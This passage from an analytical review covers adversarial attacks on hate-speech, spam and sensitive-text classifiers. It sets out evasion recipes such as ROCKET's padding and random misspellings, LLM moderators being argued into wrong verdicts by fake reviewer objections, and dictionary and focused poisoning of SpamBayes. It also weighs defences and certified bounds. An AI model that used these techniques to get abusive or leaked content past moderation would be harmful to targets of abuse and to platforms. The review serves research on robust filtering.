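Gröndahl and colleagues argue that padding exposes a deeper problem than typos or spacing. A classifier weighs all the words in a post, but a post is hateful if any part of it is, even when friendly words surround that part. They suggest looking only for signs of hate, perhaps by returning to keyword lists. Their own tests of Perspective show the risk of this approach, since adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its score from 0.02 to 0.77.

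### Do labels matter more than architecture?

Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that the type of data and how people label it matter more than the model's architecture, and recommend that researchers work on datasets instead of models. Their results on unaltered posts support this for the small models they compared. The attack results support it less. The LSTM and one CNN-GRU both used whole words and were trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, yet padding reduced the LSTM's score to 0.15 and the CNN-GRU's only to 0.50. Typos hurt the CNN-GRU more than the LSTM, although they write in the text that every attack affected the LSTM more.

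Later work with BERT supports the claim about data. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained one copy of BERT on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and another on Founta and colleagues'. On other tweets from the same sets, the copies had macro-averaged F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70. The much smaller CNN-GRU had already reached 0.70 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, though with a different split of the data.

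The two copies made very different mistakes on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short posts written to test 29 separate abilities. Some of these posts differ only in the group they mention. Among them, the copy trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly labelled 71% of posts about disabled people and 35% of posts about women, while the other copy correctly labelled 37% and 52%. Both copies had the same architecture, so most of the difference probably comes from the training data.

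HateCheck also includes five tests of disguised spelling. The table gives the percentage of hateful posts that each classifier caught, with plain statements of hatred for comparison. Each row uses different posts, so the gaps between rows show only roughly how much each disguise reduces detection.

| Test | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective (December 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hatred | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
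| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 |
| Space missing between words | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 |
| Spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Leetspeak | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |

In this test, adding spaces hurt detection more than deleting them, the reverse of what Gröndahl and colleagues found. This is likely because HateCheck's added spaces change the text more, splitting a word into single letters, as in "k i l l", while its deleted spaces join only two words, as in "Deathto all". BERT can process fragments of words, so it can often recover two joined words, but it gets little information from single letters.

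The choice of model matters more when developers use a general language model without training it on labelled posts. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested twelve such models on the same hateful posts in Tagalog, and they detected between 59% and 100% of direct threats. Performance can therefore vary widely between models even when the labelled data stays the same. The result doesn't show that architecture is responsible, because the models also differ in the text they were trained on.

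Detectors also still perform poorly on unfamiliar data. *HateBench* (2025) tested detectors on text written by language models and found that they did worse on text from newer language models. Gröndahl and colleagues' claim therefore holds up well for ordinary accuracy, but a developer who wants a detector to withstand disguised posts still has to consider how the detector processes text.

### Recognising that someone has altered a post

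A platform can try to detect that a post has been through an attack program, instead of making its classifier resist every disguise. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, built a collection of attacked texts for this purpose. They ran twelve attacks from two public software libraries, including DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, against BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, and kept the 1.5 million altered texts that changed a model's answer.

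The original texts come from six datasets, two of which consist of tweets. One is Davidson and colleagues' set (called Hatebase in TCAB), in which hateful and offensive tweets form a single "toxic" class. The other has 62,356 tweets about climate change, labelled by sentiment. The remaining four are one set of Wikipedia comments, one set of comments on news sites, and two sets of film reviews.

On the abuse datasets, Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic posts that the model had flagged, so every success is an abusive post that the model no longer flagged. Each attack could query the model up to 500 times per post. On the Hatebase tweets, TextFooler succeeded 83% of the time, DeepWordBug 76%, and the least effective attack 13%.

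Some of the altered posts were no longer abusive. Asthana and colleagues had five paid workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale and compared the median rating with the original label. The two agreed for 80.7% of the Hatebase tweets but only 48.3% of the climate tweets. Agreement was about 81% for the other abuse sets, and 51% and 52% for the film reviews. One attack on a review replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which changes the review's actual sentiment as well as the model's prediction.

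DeepWordBug preserved 87% of the labels on Hatebase tweets. Multiplying this by its 76% success rate suggests that about 66% of the attacked tweets both got past the model and still read as toxic. The same calculation gives 68% for TextFooler.

A text can keep its label even if its meaning changes, because an insult can remain toxic after an attack changes the accusation. However, the workers rated only altered texts. Some might have disagreed with the original labels even if they had seen the unaltered texts, especially since labellers' views of dialect and offence affect this dataset.

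Asthana and colleagues then trained programs to recognise the attacks. They started with a version of BERT trained for this task and added three kinds of measurement. The first describes the surface of the text, such as punctuation, capital letters and average word length. The second is the probability a language model assigns to each word, which is usually low for a typo or an odd synonym. The third describes the attacked classifier's internal responses, which the platform can measure because it owns the classifier.

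Averaged over all datasets and models, the programs detected attacks with 91.7% accuracy and named them with 66.7% accuracy. Guessing among the twelve possible answers would be right about 8% of the time. On the Hatebase tweets, the best programs detected attacks with 89% to 94% accuracy, depending on the model under attack, and named them with 62% to 64% accuracy. Naming an attack could help investigators link accounts that use the same software, since many attackers will probably use a public tool instead of writing their own.

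These detection figures give equal weight to altered and unaltered texts, but on a real platform most posts would be unaltered. If 100 of 10,000 posts are altered and a detector correctly classifies 93% of each kind, it flags 93 altered posts and 693 unaltered ones, so only about 12% of the flagged posts are altered. A platform could use the flags to choose posts for a closer check, but blocking every flagged post would remove far more unaltered posts than altered ones.

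The detectors were also trained on the same attacks used to test them. None of the twelve attacks deletes every space or pads a post with innocent words. A post without spaces would probably be easy to recognise from its average word length. Padding would be harder to detect, because adding ordinary, correctly spelled words to a post changes few of its surface features.

### Language models as moderators

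Large language models can recognise misspelled words because they have been trained on so much informal writing. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked several models for the standard form of unconventional spellings found on Twitter, and all of them did well. But recognising a word in isolation is easier than judging a whole disguised post.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three fairly small open models on HateCheck without further training. With the best prompt for each model, Llama 3 8B reached a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.85, Mistral 7B 0.82 and Flan-T5-XL 0.76. Disguised spelling still caused errors. When the prompt gave no definition of hate speech, Mistral missed about 21% of the hateful posts in a category named after leetspeak. Röttger and colleagues' two BERT models had missed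 more than half of the leetspeak posts, though the two groups of posts may not be identical.

Llama's result may be inflated. The model did best on HateCheck when the prompt did not define hate speech, which Melis and colleagues consider a possible sign that the test posts were in its training data. The posts have been public for years, and researchers still use them to examine current commercial models, as in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). High scores on HateCheck are therefore weaker evidence than high scores on new posts would be.

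In one test, Llama also mislabelled 94% of the posts that quoted a hateful statement to condemn it. Melis and colleagues take this as evidence that language models still rely on particular words and sentence patterns. A model can therefore recover a disguised word and still misjudge the post.

Filters in daily use can be much weaker. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's machine-learning filter for live chat. They sent messages to channels that only they could see, with the relevant filters set to maximum strength. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages, fewer than the language models tested for comparison.

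AutoMod's decisions depended heavily on slurs. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages it had missed, it caught all of them. They then used GPT-4o to disguise 50 offensive fragments in six ways, including added spaces, added punctuation and altered spelling. AutoMod caught all 50 in their original form but as few as 4% of them after some of the changes. It recognised certain very common slurs under every disguise except reversed text.

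A filter that looks for keywords, as Gröndahl and colleagues suggest, should be hard to evade by adding friendly words, but AutoMod's results point to drawbacks of reacting to slurs. It missed most hatred expressed without them, and even at a more lenient setting it blocked 89.5% of harmless statements that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people.

People who post abuse use similar disguises without any attack software. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) found deliberate misspellings and punctuation inserted into slurs, along with new code words such as "salads" used as a term of hate. Spelling correction and character-based models can help with the misspellings but not with code words, which are ordinary words spelled correctly. A model can recognise a code word only from context or recent examples.

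Language models can also be argued out of a correct answer, a weakness the older classifiers lacked. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which human reviewers comment on a model's verdict before it becomes final. When they challenged initially correct verdicts with objections written in a reviewer's style, the models' performance fell substantially on two hate-speech datasets, and it fell further over several turns. Someone posing as a reviewer could therefore get a hateful post approved, or a harmless one removed, without changing the post.

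## Attacks that see only the filter's decision

When a filter blocks a post, the person who wrote it learns only that it was blocked. DeepWordBug, TextFooler and ReinforceBug require more information, because they choose edits based on how the classifier's confidence changes. Chen and colleagues tested how well such attacks work with only the filter's decision. They also built their own attack, ROCKET, from tricks that ordinary users try. ROCKET got 72.4% of abusive tweets past a BERT classifier, but succeeded on only 6.5% of messages from Enron-Spam.

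### What a real attacker needs

Chen and colleagues want researchers to use security tasks instead of film reviews and to give the attacker realistic access. Researchers alter texts either to show what an outsider could do or to improve their own model. An outsider sees only the model's decisions, while an owner can see everything, so neither case fits well with the setting most papers assume, in which the attacker sees the model's scores. Google's Perspective is one exception because it gives outsiders a toxicity score, but that score helps an attacker only against sites that rely on Perspective.

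They also object to the rule that changes must be imperceptible. Many attacks reject an altered text if its similarity to the original falls below a threshold or if a language model scores it as unnatural. But a person posting abuse doesn't need the changes to be imperceptible, as long as the target still understands the insult.

Chen and colleagues also doubt that many attackers would send hundreds of queries per message, or use synonym databases and language models to write each one. They collected examples from Chinese social media of users inserting, deleting or replacing characters, or padding posts with irrelevant words. They therefore judge an attack first by its success rate, the validity of its messages and the number of queries it needs, and then by how small and fluent the changes are.

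### The AdvBench collection

To test attacks on suitable tasks, Chen and colleagues assembled AdvBench, which has two datasets for each of five tasks:

- Toxic text: Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and comments by Wikipedia editors from a competition called Jigsaw.
- Spam: Enron-Spam and the SpamAssassin corpus.
- Sensitive information: EDENCE and FAS, the two sets of labelled Enron text described earlier.
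- Misinformation: LUN, which mixes satire, hoaxes and propaganda with agency news, and SATNews, which mixes satire with ordinary news.
- Disinformation: CGFake, which contains computer-generated product reviews, and Amazon-LB, which contains reviews of luxury beauty products.

Some of these datasets fit the collection's purpose poorly. The satire in SATNews comes from websites that openly call themselves satirical, so their writers have little reason to evade a detector. The Amazon-LB labels show whether a review is verified, not whether it is honest.

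Chen and colleagues mixed Enron-Spam's six subsets, dropped the subject lines, and removed duplicates and unusual messages, which left 25,692 of the original 33,716. They also merged hateful and offensive tweets into one class, so most of the "hateful" tweets in their results are merely offensive. The group's code repository, *Advbench* (thunlp, 2022), has both the original and processed data.

A better-known dataset is also called AdvBench. Zou and colleagues published it in 2023, with 520 harmful requests for testing whether chatbots refuse them. In recent papers, such as *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), the name usually refers to this dataset. The two are easy to confuse. For example, in *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) credit the 520 requests to Zou and colleagues in a table but credit AdvBench to Chen and colleagues in the text.

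### How ROCKET works

ROCKET combines padding with random misspellings:

1. Add many copies of one harmless word before or after the message.
2. List the content words of the original message, leaving out common words such as "the".
3. Pick a few of these words at random and make a random edit to each. The edit can insert a space or a stray character, delete a character, swap two neighbours, or replace one character with another ("foo1ish").
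4. Submit the message, and stop if it passes.
5. Otherwise edit the same words again, for two or three rounds, then move on to other words until the message passes or the edits reach a set limit.

A blocked message gives ROCKET no guidance about what to try next, and it needs none, because it never ranks the words.

Chen and colleagues chose the padding words by comparing word frequencies in the two classes and then using their judgement. The attack adds 180 copies of "peace" to the end of toxic posts. It adds 10 copies of the symbol ">" to the start of spam and 30 to the end. Email programs use this symbol to mark quoted text. For sensitive text, the attack adds 20 copies of "any".

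On tweets, the padding accounts for nearly all the change. Each "peace" with its space takes six characters, so 180 copies add 1,080. The average edit distance between the original and altered tweets was 1,083, which leaves about three characters for misspellings. Davidson and colleagues' own classifier had resisted padding in Gröndahl and colleagues' tests because most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive. Chen and colleagues moved those tweets into the hateful class, which probably made friendly words a much stronger sign of a harmless post.

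These padded tweets would also be too long to post from an ordinary Twitter account, which is limited to 280 characters per tweet. At most 46 copies of "peace" would fit, even without the insult. The 72.4% success rate therefore applies to attacks on a classifier that accepts text of any length, and an attack that stayed within the limit might succeed less often.

### Results against BERT

The main competing attack in these tests was BERT-Attack, published by Li, Ma and colleagues in 2020. It normally ranks words by how much the classifier's confidence depends on them, then uses a separate copy of BERT to suggest replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. Chen and colleagues ran BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug and three other attacks with access only to the classifier's decisions.

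The table gives each attack's success rate in per cent, with the average number of queries in brackets. It lists the datasets from shortest texts to longest. The DeepWordBug results are for the stronger of two settings.

| Dataset | Average words | BERT's accuracy before attack | ROCKET | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets | 14 | 95.7 | 72.4 (19) | 56.8 (139) | 85.4 (22) |
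| EDENCE | 22 | 96.3 | 84.5 (21) | 90.3 (141) | 79.9 (27) |
| FAS | 29 | 97.8 | 82.0 (53) | 92.4 (306) | 77.6 (40) |
| Jigsaw | 58 | 95.5 | 64.2 (79) | 40.4 (451) | 57.6 (46) |
| CGFake | 67 | 99.1 | 97.2 (37) | 94.6 (401) | 68.8 (75) |
| Amazon-LB | 100 | 92.1 | 38.7 (219) | 43.0 (1,625) | 12.4 (162) |
| SpamAssassin | 309 | 99.3 | 1.1 (60) | 2.2 (4,336) | 0.0 (264) |
| Enron-Spam | 312 | 99.7 | 6.5 (57) | 1.4 (2,955) | 0.0 (182) |
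| LUN | 499 | 99.2 | 7.2 (300) | 7.0 (3,967) | 0.2 (287) |
| SATNews | 647 | 96.6 | 4.4 (324) | 30.6 (5,102) | 1.9 (431) |

ROCKET had the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, but it needed far fewer queries than BERT-Attack on all ten. It averaged 18.5 queries per tweet, compared with 139 for BERT-Attack. For a person posting by hand, even 18 blocked posts in a row might get the account suspended.

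A real attacker would also need somewhat more than 18.5 queries. Chen and colleagues set the number of padding words and the limits on edits partly according to how well the attack performed. A real attacker would have to find good settings by sending test messages, which the averages don't include.

The comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage because they were designed to use confidence scores. In 2021, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi had already published an attack that needs only a classifier's decisions, and Chen and colleagues list it in their survey but didn't test it. The results show that a crude attack can match sophisticated ones deprived of scores, but not how it compares with a sophisticated attack designed to work without them.

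### Did the messages keep their meaning?

Three people judged whether each altered text kept the harmful meaning of the original, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 2 (all of it). For each attack, they rated 100 pairs of toxic texts and 100 pairs of disinformation texts. On toxic text, ROCKET scored 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.45 at its weaker setting and 1.03 at its stronger one, TextFooler 0.87, and BERT-Attack 0.35.

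An average of 0.35 means that at least 65 of BERT-Attack's 100 texts scored zero. Chen and colleagues suspect that the scores were low because the attack used very uncommon words. Another likely cause is that a replacement word can fit the sentence but change its meaning. In their opening example, PWWS, a synonym attack, turned a vulgar complaint about a toaster into one about a "wassailer". They also show a version in the style of a real user, which keeps the meaning but puts a space inside the swear word and adds "peace" at the end.

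These ratings change the ranking on tweets. DeepWordBug had a higher success rate than ROCKET (85.4% against 72.4%), but its average rating of 1.03 means that at most 51 of its 100 rated texts fully kept their meaning. If tweets kept their meaning as often as toxic text in general, DeepWordBug got at most 44% of them past the filter with the abuse intact, compared with about 71% for ROCKET. BERT-Attack got at most 20% through with any abusive meaning left.

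Other studies report better results for the older attacks. Asthana and colleagues asked workers only whether each tweet was still toxic, and the workers judged that 87% of DeepWordBug's successful tweets were. *HateBench* checked 30 hateful texts after each of several attacks. Apart from one attack that paraphrased the whole text, between 71.4% and 100% of the results were still hateful towards the same group, and attacks that replaced words usually produced better text than the others. Word replacement therefore doesn't always destroy an insult. BERT-Attack may have scored so badly because, without confidence scores, it had to replace many words before it found the ones that affected the classifier's decision. Like Chen and colleagues, *HateBench* found that attacks need many queries, with most taking more than 100 per text.

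Nobody rated the altered spam or the altered sensitive text. For spam, this matters less than it could have, because ROCKET successfully altered only 6.5% of the messages. But ROCKET misspells any content word and has no rule that protects links, so some of those messages may have contained links that no longer worked.

### Why spam was harder to disguise

ROCKET succeeded on 39% to 97% of texts in every dataset that averages 100 words or fewer, but on no more than 7.2% in every dataset that averages over 300. A long message contains many clues, so the classifier can still use the rest after an attack alters a few.

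Part of this comes from ROCKET's settings. Its 180 copies of "peace" make up about 93% of an average altered tweet, while its 40 ">" symbols make up about 11% of an average altered Enron email. Chen and colleagues also allowed at most 30 edits on spam and 180 on toxic text, so they altered the longest messages proportionally less. The ">" symbol was probably a weak choice too. Lowd and Meek's spammer searched for the words that did most to make a message look legitimate, and on Enron-Spam the names of Enron's employees and projects would be obvious candidates. The 6.5% is therefore a poor guide to what a spammer willing to add several paragraphs could achieve.

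BERT-Attack succeeded on just 1.4% of Enron messages after almost 3,000 queries each. It doesn't use ROCKET's settings, so they can't explain this result. A better explanation is that the attacker sees only the filter's decision, not its scores. Deleting any one word from a 300-word spam email will rarely change that decision, so the attacker can't tell which words matter. In a 14-word tweet, deleting the one offensive word may change the decision and so show the attacker which word to alter. This would account for DeepWordBug's success rates of 85.4% on tweets and 0% on Enron-Spam.

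DeepWordBug had done far better on Enron mail in its own paper, where it cut a filter's accuracy from 99% to about 40%. In that experiment, the attack could see the filter's scores, and the filter was an LSTM that treated every misspelled word as "unknown". BERT reads fragments of words, so the change of model may explain some of the difference.

BERT's high accuracy on spam doesn't explain this result, because BERT was also 99.1% accurate on the computer-generated reviews in CGFake, where ROCKET fooled it 97.2% of the time. A classifier can be very accurate because it has found one reliable clue, which an attacker may remove with a few edits, or because it has found dozens. Enron-Spam offers dozens, since its ham comes from one company and its spam from elsewhere and later, and these differences show throughout the text.

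Both classes in EDENCE and in FAS come from Enron's own email, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising the company. The texts are also very short, averaging 22 and 29 words, because the datasets store text as parsed sentences. EDENCE therefore differs from Enron-Spam in both text length and the kind of clue available, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes to the gap between 84.5% on EDENCE and 6.5% on Enron-Spam. Attacking single sentences from Enron-Spam would help separate the two effects.

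Testing on the sentence-length texts also makes leaking a document look easier than it is. Suppose a filter checks each sentence of an outgoing email and blocks the email if it flags any of them. If each disguised sentence has an 84.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, an email with five such sentences gets through 43% of the time and one with ten gets through 19% of the time.

### A defence built for synonyms

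Chen and colleagues tried one defence, a 2021 method by Mozes and colleagues. Synonym attacks tend to introduce rare words, so the method replaces words that were rare in the training data with more common ones. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the method detected and, in brackets, the percentage for which it also restored the correct label.

| Attack | Davidson tweets | EDENCE | FAS |
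|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 89.8 (87.8) | 58.8 (46.6) | 71.2 (61.9) |
| TextFooler | 86.0 (85.0) | 53.2 (43.4) | 63.8 (56.9) |
| BERT-Attack | 33.5 (17.0) | 33.9 (25.3) | 37.9 (27.9) |
| ROCKET | 30.0 (12.8) | 15.8 (8.1) | 13.1 (5.6) |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 1.4 (0.9) | 1.9 (0.9) | 1.8 (0.1) |

The method worked well against the synonym attacks it was designed for but almost never worked against misspellings. This supports the complaint that defence research has concentrated on attacks few real people use. The result doesn't show that ROCKET is hard to stop, because Chen and colleagues didn't try a spelling corrector, a character-based model or adversarial training, all of which had reduced the damage from misspellings in earlier work. A rule that collapses repeated words would remove nearly all the padding from a tweet, although an attacker could respond by varying the friendly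 words.

A filter that looks for unnatural text might miss the padding. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and researchers often use it as a test of fluency. ROCKET lowered the perplexity of tweets by 98% while adding about 45 grammatical errors to each. Chen and colleagues were surprised by the low perplexity and suggest that it comes from language models' exposure to informal writing. Repetition is a simpler explanation, because the next word is easy to guess after a few dozen copies of "peace". Perplexity rose on the Amazon reviews, which received only 11 copies of "up".

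Chen and colleagues tested only one target model, BERT-base, and say they lacked the computing resources to test more on ten datasets. They acknowledge that their rules came partly from intuition, alongside users' real posts, practitioners' experience, earlier papers and reports from competitions. ROCKET is therefore an informed guess at what attackers do. To find out how close the guess is, researchers would need to study blocked posts and their later versions.

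### The case for hiding the changes

The requirement that changes be imperceptible came from research on images, where an attacker can alter pixels without anyone noticing. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, applies the requirement to text. It argues that people and grammar-checking software easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so an attack that produces them will struggle against a real system. Chen and colleagues take almost the opposite position, and both positions rest on a claim about what real systems are like.

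Which claim is right depends on who sees the message after it passes the filter. A scam email has to win the reader's trust, and 40 stray symbols won't help. An employee leaking documents may have to get past a human auditor as well as a program. On social media, other users can report a post that the classifier missed, but the abuser may have achieved their aim as soon as the target reads it. Chen and colleagues' ranking of goals therefore suits hate speech better than fraud.

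Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "imperceptible". *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks meant to make changes readers can't see from attacks meant to preserve the text's meaning. ROCKET's changes are deliberately visible but preserve the meaning. BERT-Attack often changed the meaning, although preserving it is the usual reason for preferring synonyms to typos.

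An attack can be invisible to readers and also preserve a post's meaning. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) reviews one that used lookalike and zero-width characters to cut a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Such changes need no language model or synonym list, although a platform can strip out zero-width characters before classifying a post. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) describes another character-level attack that fooled both BERT and the larger Llama 2 while keeping texts very similar to the originals.

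Chen and colleagues haven't persuaded the field to drop the requirement that attacks be imperceptible. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still calls imperceptibility necessary, and some of the newest papers on decision-based attacks include it in their definition of a good attack.

### Attacks with fewer queries, or none

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, assume that the attacker sees only the classifier's decisions and can make only a few queries, since queries cost money and a stream of near-identical messages attracts attention. They allow only synonym swaps, and look for text that fools the classifier while being as fluent and as similar to the original as possible.

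Their attack swaps random words for synonyms until the decision changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. It then tries further random swaps at the altered positions. Before querying the filter with a new version, it estimates whether that version is promising from its similarity to the original, its fluency, and a running count of which positions were altered in versions that fooled the filter. The count substitutes for the missing confidence scores. The search can't start unless some set of synonyms changes the decision, which could be a problem with long spam. In Hotoğlu and colleagues' tests, synonyms barely affected filters trained on Enron-Spam.

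*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) assumes that the attacker can't see even the classifier's decisions. A message might be delivered or removed for reasons unrelated to the classifier, so the outcome doesn't reliably reveal what the classifier decided. The attacker instead trains a substitute classifier on a different dataset for the same task. The attacker then keeps the first half of the message and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to write a new second half, steering it towards words that the substitute would misclassify. The attacker sends the result once, without testing it.

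On four of AdvBench's five tasks, Q-faker was compared with older attacks limited to 10 queries. It succeeded on 54.6% of EDENCE texts and 43.3% of FAS texts, while the best rival reached 4.1% and 10.0%. On SpamAssassin it reached 5.1% and on Enron-Spam 0.7%, which was still the highest rate of any attack in the comparison. Attacks that rank words by testing them one at a time were nearly certain to fail under the limit, because ranking the words in even a 22-word sentence takes more than 10 queries. The comparison did not include ROCKET, which doesn't rank words.

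The substitute's training data was also less independent than Na and colleagues claim. They say the two datasets for each task were collected separately, but EDENCE and FAS both label text from the Enron corpus, and some of Enron-Spam's spam comes from SpamAssassin. An outsider attacking a company's filter would not have such closely related data unless the company's email had leaked.

Four people checked a sample of the rewritten texts and correctly recognised 82% of those from FAS, close to the 84% for the originals. They rated how well the meaning survived at 3.84 out of 5. That would be good enough for an insult, but a leak has to convey particular facts. If a language model has invented the second half of each sentence, the text can still look sensitive to a judge but be useless to its recipient.

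## Poisoned training email

The attacks described so far alter only the message. A spammer can also alter the classifier, because many spam filters keep learning from the mail they receive. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by adding 101 messages to a training set of 10,000. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

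### How an outsider gets into the training set

Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on all its users' email. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers. They assume that the organisation labels every email from the attacker as spam.

This attack relies on correct labelling. Users who sort their mail by hand will rightly mark the attacker's emails as spam, and the filter will then learn to treat the words in those emails as signs of spam, which does the damage. An organisation that retrains on all incoming mail will include the attacker's emails automatically. If it retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write emails that the current filter misclassifies, which may also be possible.

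The attacker here wants the filter to block legitimate email (ham), either so much of it that users stop relying on the filter and see the spam, or just one particular message.

### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, each of the attacker's emails contains a huge list of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives every word a score,

score(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of training spam that contains the word and h is the share of training ham that contains it. It moderates the scores of words it has seldom seen, then combines up to 150 of the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything between is "unsure".

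In an invented example, a training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. "Meeting" appears in 500 ham and 25 spam messages, and "pipeline" in 20 ham and 1 spam. Both words score about 0.05, a strong sign of ham. After the filter trains on 101 dictionary emails as spam, the score for "meeting" rises to only 0.20, but the score for "pipeline" rises to 0.83. So few emails are enough because most words are rare, and a hundred extra appearances in spam outweigh a rare word's few appearances in ham.

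Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on the TREC 2005 corpus, whose ham is largely Enron mail. They compared a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet discussion posts. The Usenet list, which produced the 36% figure, did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings that people use in email. In a simulated attack with every possible word, the filter soon marked all ham as spam.

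The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. When the attacker's emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An ordinary message had roughly 290 words, while each of the attacker's had roughly 90,000, the length of a novel. A simple limit on the size of training messages would exclude the attacker's emails. Splitting the text of 101 of them into emails of ordinary length would produce about 32,000 emails, three times as many as in the original training set. A shorter list of well-chosen words would reduce that number. Nelson and colleagues mention that attackers could adapt to checks on size, but they didn't test this.

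### Blocking one chosen email

An attacker who can guess what a particular email will contain needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. For example, a contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid sends spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks the bid when it arrives.

The test targeted 20 ham emails, using a training set of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. (The attack emails equal 6% of the training set, not 16% as stated in the paper.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's decision changed for 12 of the 20 targets (60%). With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. The attack works despite wrong guesses because the spam scores of words in the attack emails rise much more than those of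 other words fall.

### Two defences for SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before training on it. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the new one, and compares their mistakes on 50 further messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it adds too many mistakes on average.

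RONI caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly recognised ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The margin is fairly narrow for such a small experiment. RONI failed completely against focused attacks, because an email written to block a future message, such as next week's bid, does no visible harm to the classification of mail already in the training set.

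The other defence recalculates the thresholds for "ham" and "spam" from the training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of all mail, so spam should still score higher than ham. With this defence, the filter never marked ham as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. The paper's conclusion calls both defences successful, which is generous to this one because users would still have to sort the spam themselves.

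### Bounding the damage from any attack

RONI's perfect result against dictionary emails is little evidence of how it would perform against attacks not yet invented. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for a limit on the damage that any poisoning attack could do despite a given defence.

In this setting, the defender starts with n clean training examples and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones, so ε = 0.03 means 3 poisoned messages for every 100 clean ones. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method. The defender discards outliers, which are examples unlike the rest of their class, and trains a linear classifier on what remains.

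For text, each example is a list of word counts, x, with a label y of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier is a support vector machine, which learns a list of word weights, θ, by minimising the hinge loss:

loss(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y × (θ · x)).

Here θ · x is the message's total score. The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and keeps growing as the score moves further to the wrong side.

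Two outlier filters decide which examples survive. The sphere filter discards an example that is too far from the average of its class. The slab filter looks only at the line joining the two class averages and discards an example that lies too far along it. Let F be the set of all possible examples that would pass both filters. The attacker chooses poison from F to make the loss as large as possible, and the defender then chooses the weights that make it as small as possible. The result is the minimax loss,

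M = max over poison in F of [ min over θ of (total loss on clean and poisoned data) / n ].

Computing M directly would mean searching every possible set of poisoned messages. Steinhardt and colleagues instead reverse the order, so that the attacker chooses after seeing the weights. This can only help the attacker, so it gives an upper limit on M. It also simplifies the attacker's choice, because against fixed weights the best poison is many copies of the single worst message in F. For any θ,

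M ≤ (average loss on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of any example in F).

Suppose some set of weights has an average loss of 0.05 on clean mail, and the worst message that could pass the filters has a loss of 4. With 3% poison, the limit on average loss is 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17. Every misclassified message has a loss of at least 1, so at most 17% of messages are misclassified. With 30% poison, the same weights give a limit of 1.25, which is too high to rule out every message being misclassified.

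The algorithm searches for the weights with the lowest limit. It repeatedly finds the worst message for the current weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The lowest limit it finds is the certificate. The messages it finds also form an actual attack, so the researchers can compare the certificate with damage they know to be possible.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers every attack that adds no more than the stated share of poison, including ones nobody has thought of. It is approximate because it assumes that the average loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that discarding outliers doesn't remove clean examples the classifier needs. It also requires a loss, such as the hinge loss, for which training can reliably find the best weights. Neural networks don't meet this condition.

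A certificate that limits average loss doesn't protect any particular message. A focused attack that hides one bid barely changes the average, so a filter with an excellent certificate could still lose that bid. The owner of a filter already in use also can't calculate the certificate from mail that may be poisoned, because the calculation needs clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the certificate for comparing defences at the design stage.

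The main results also depend on filters that use the true average of each class, which a real defender has to estimate from data that may be poisoned. The table shows the results for four datasets with these idealised filters.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Highest error found under attack | Certified limit |
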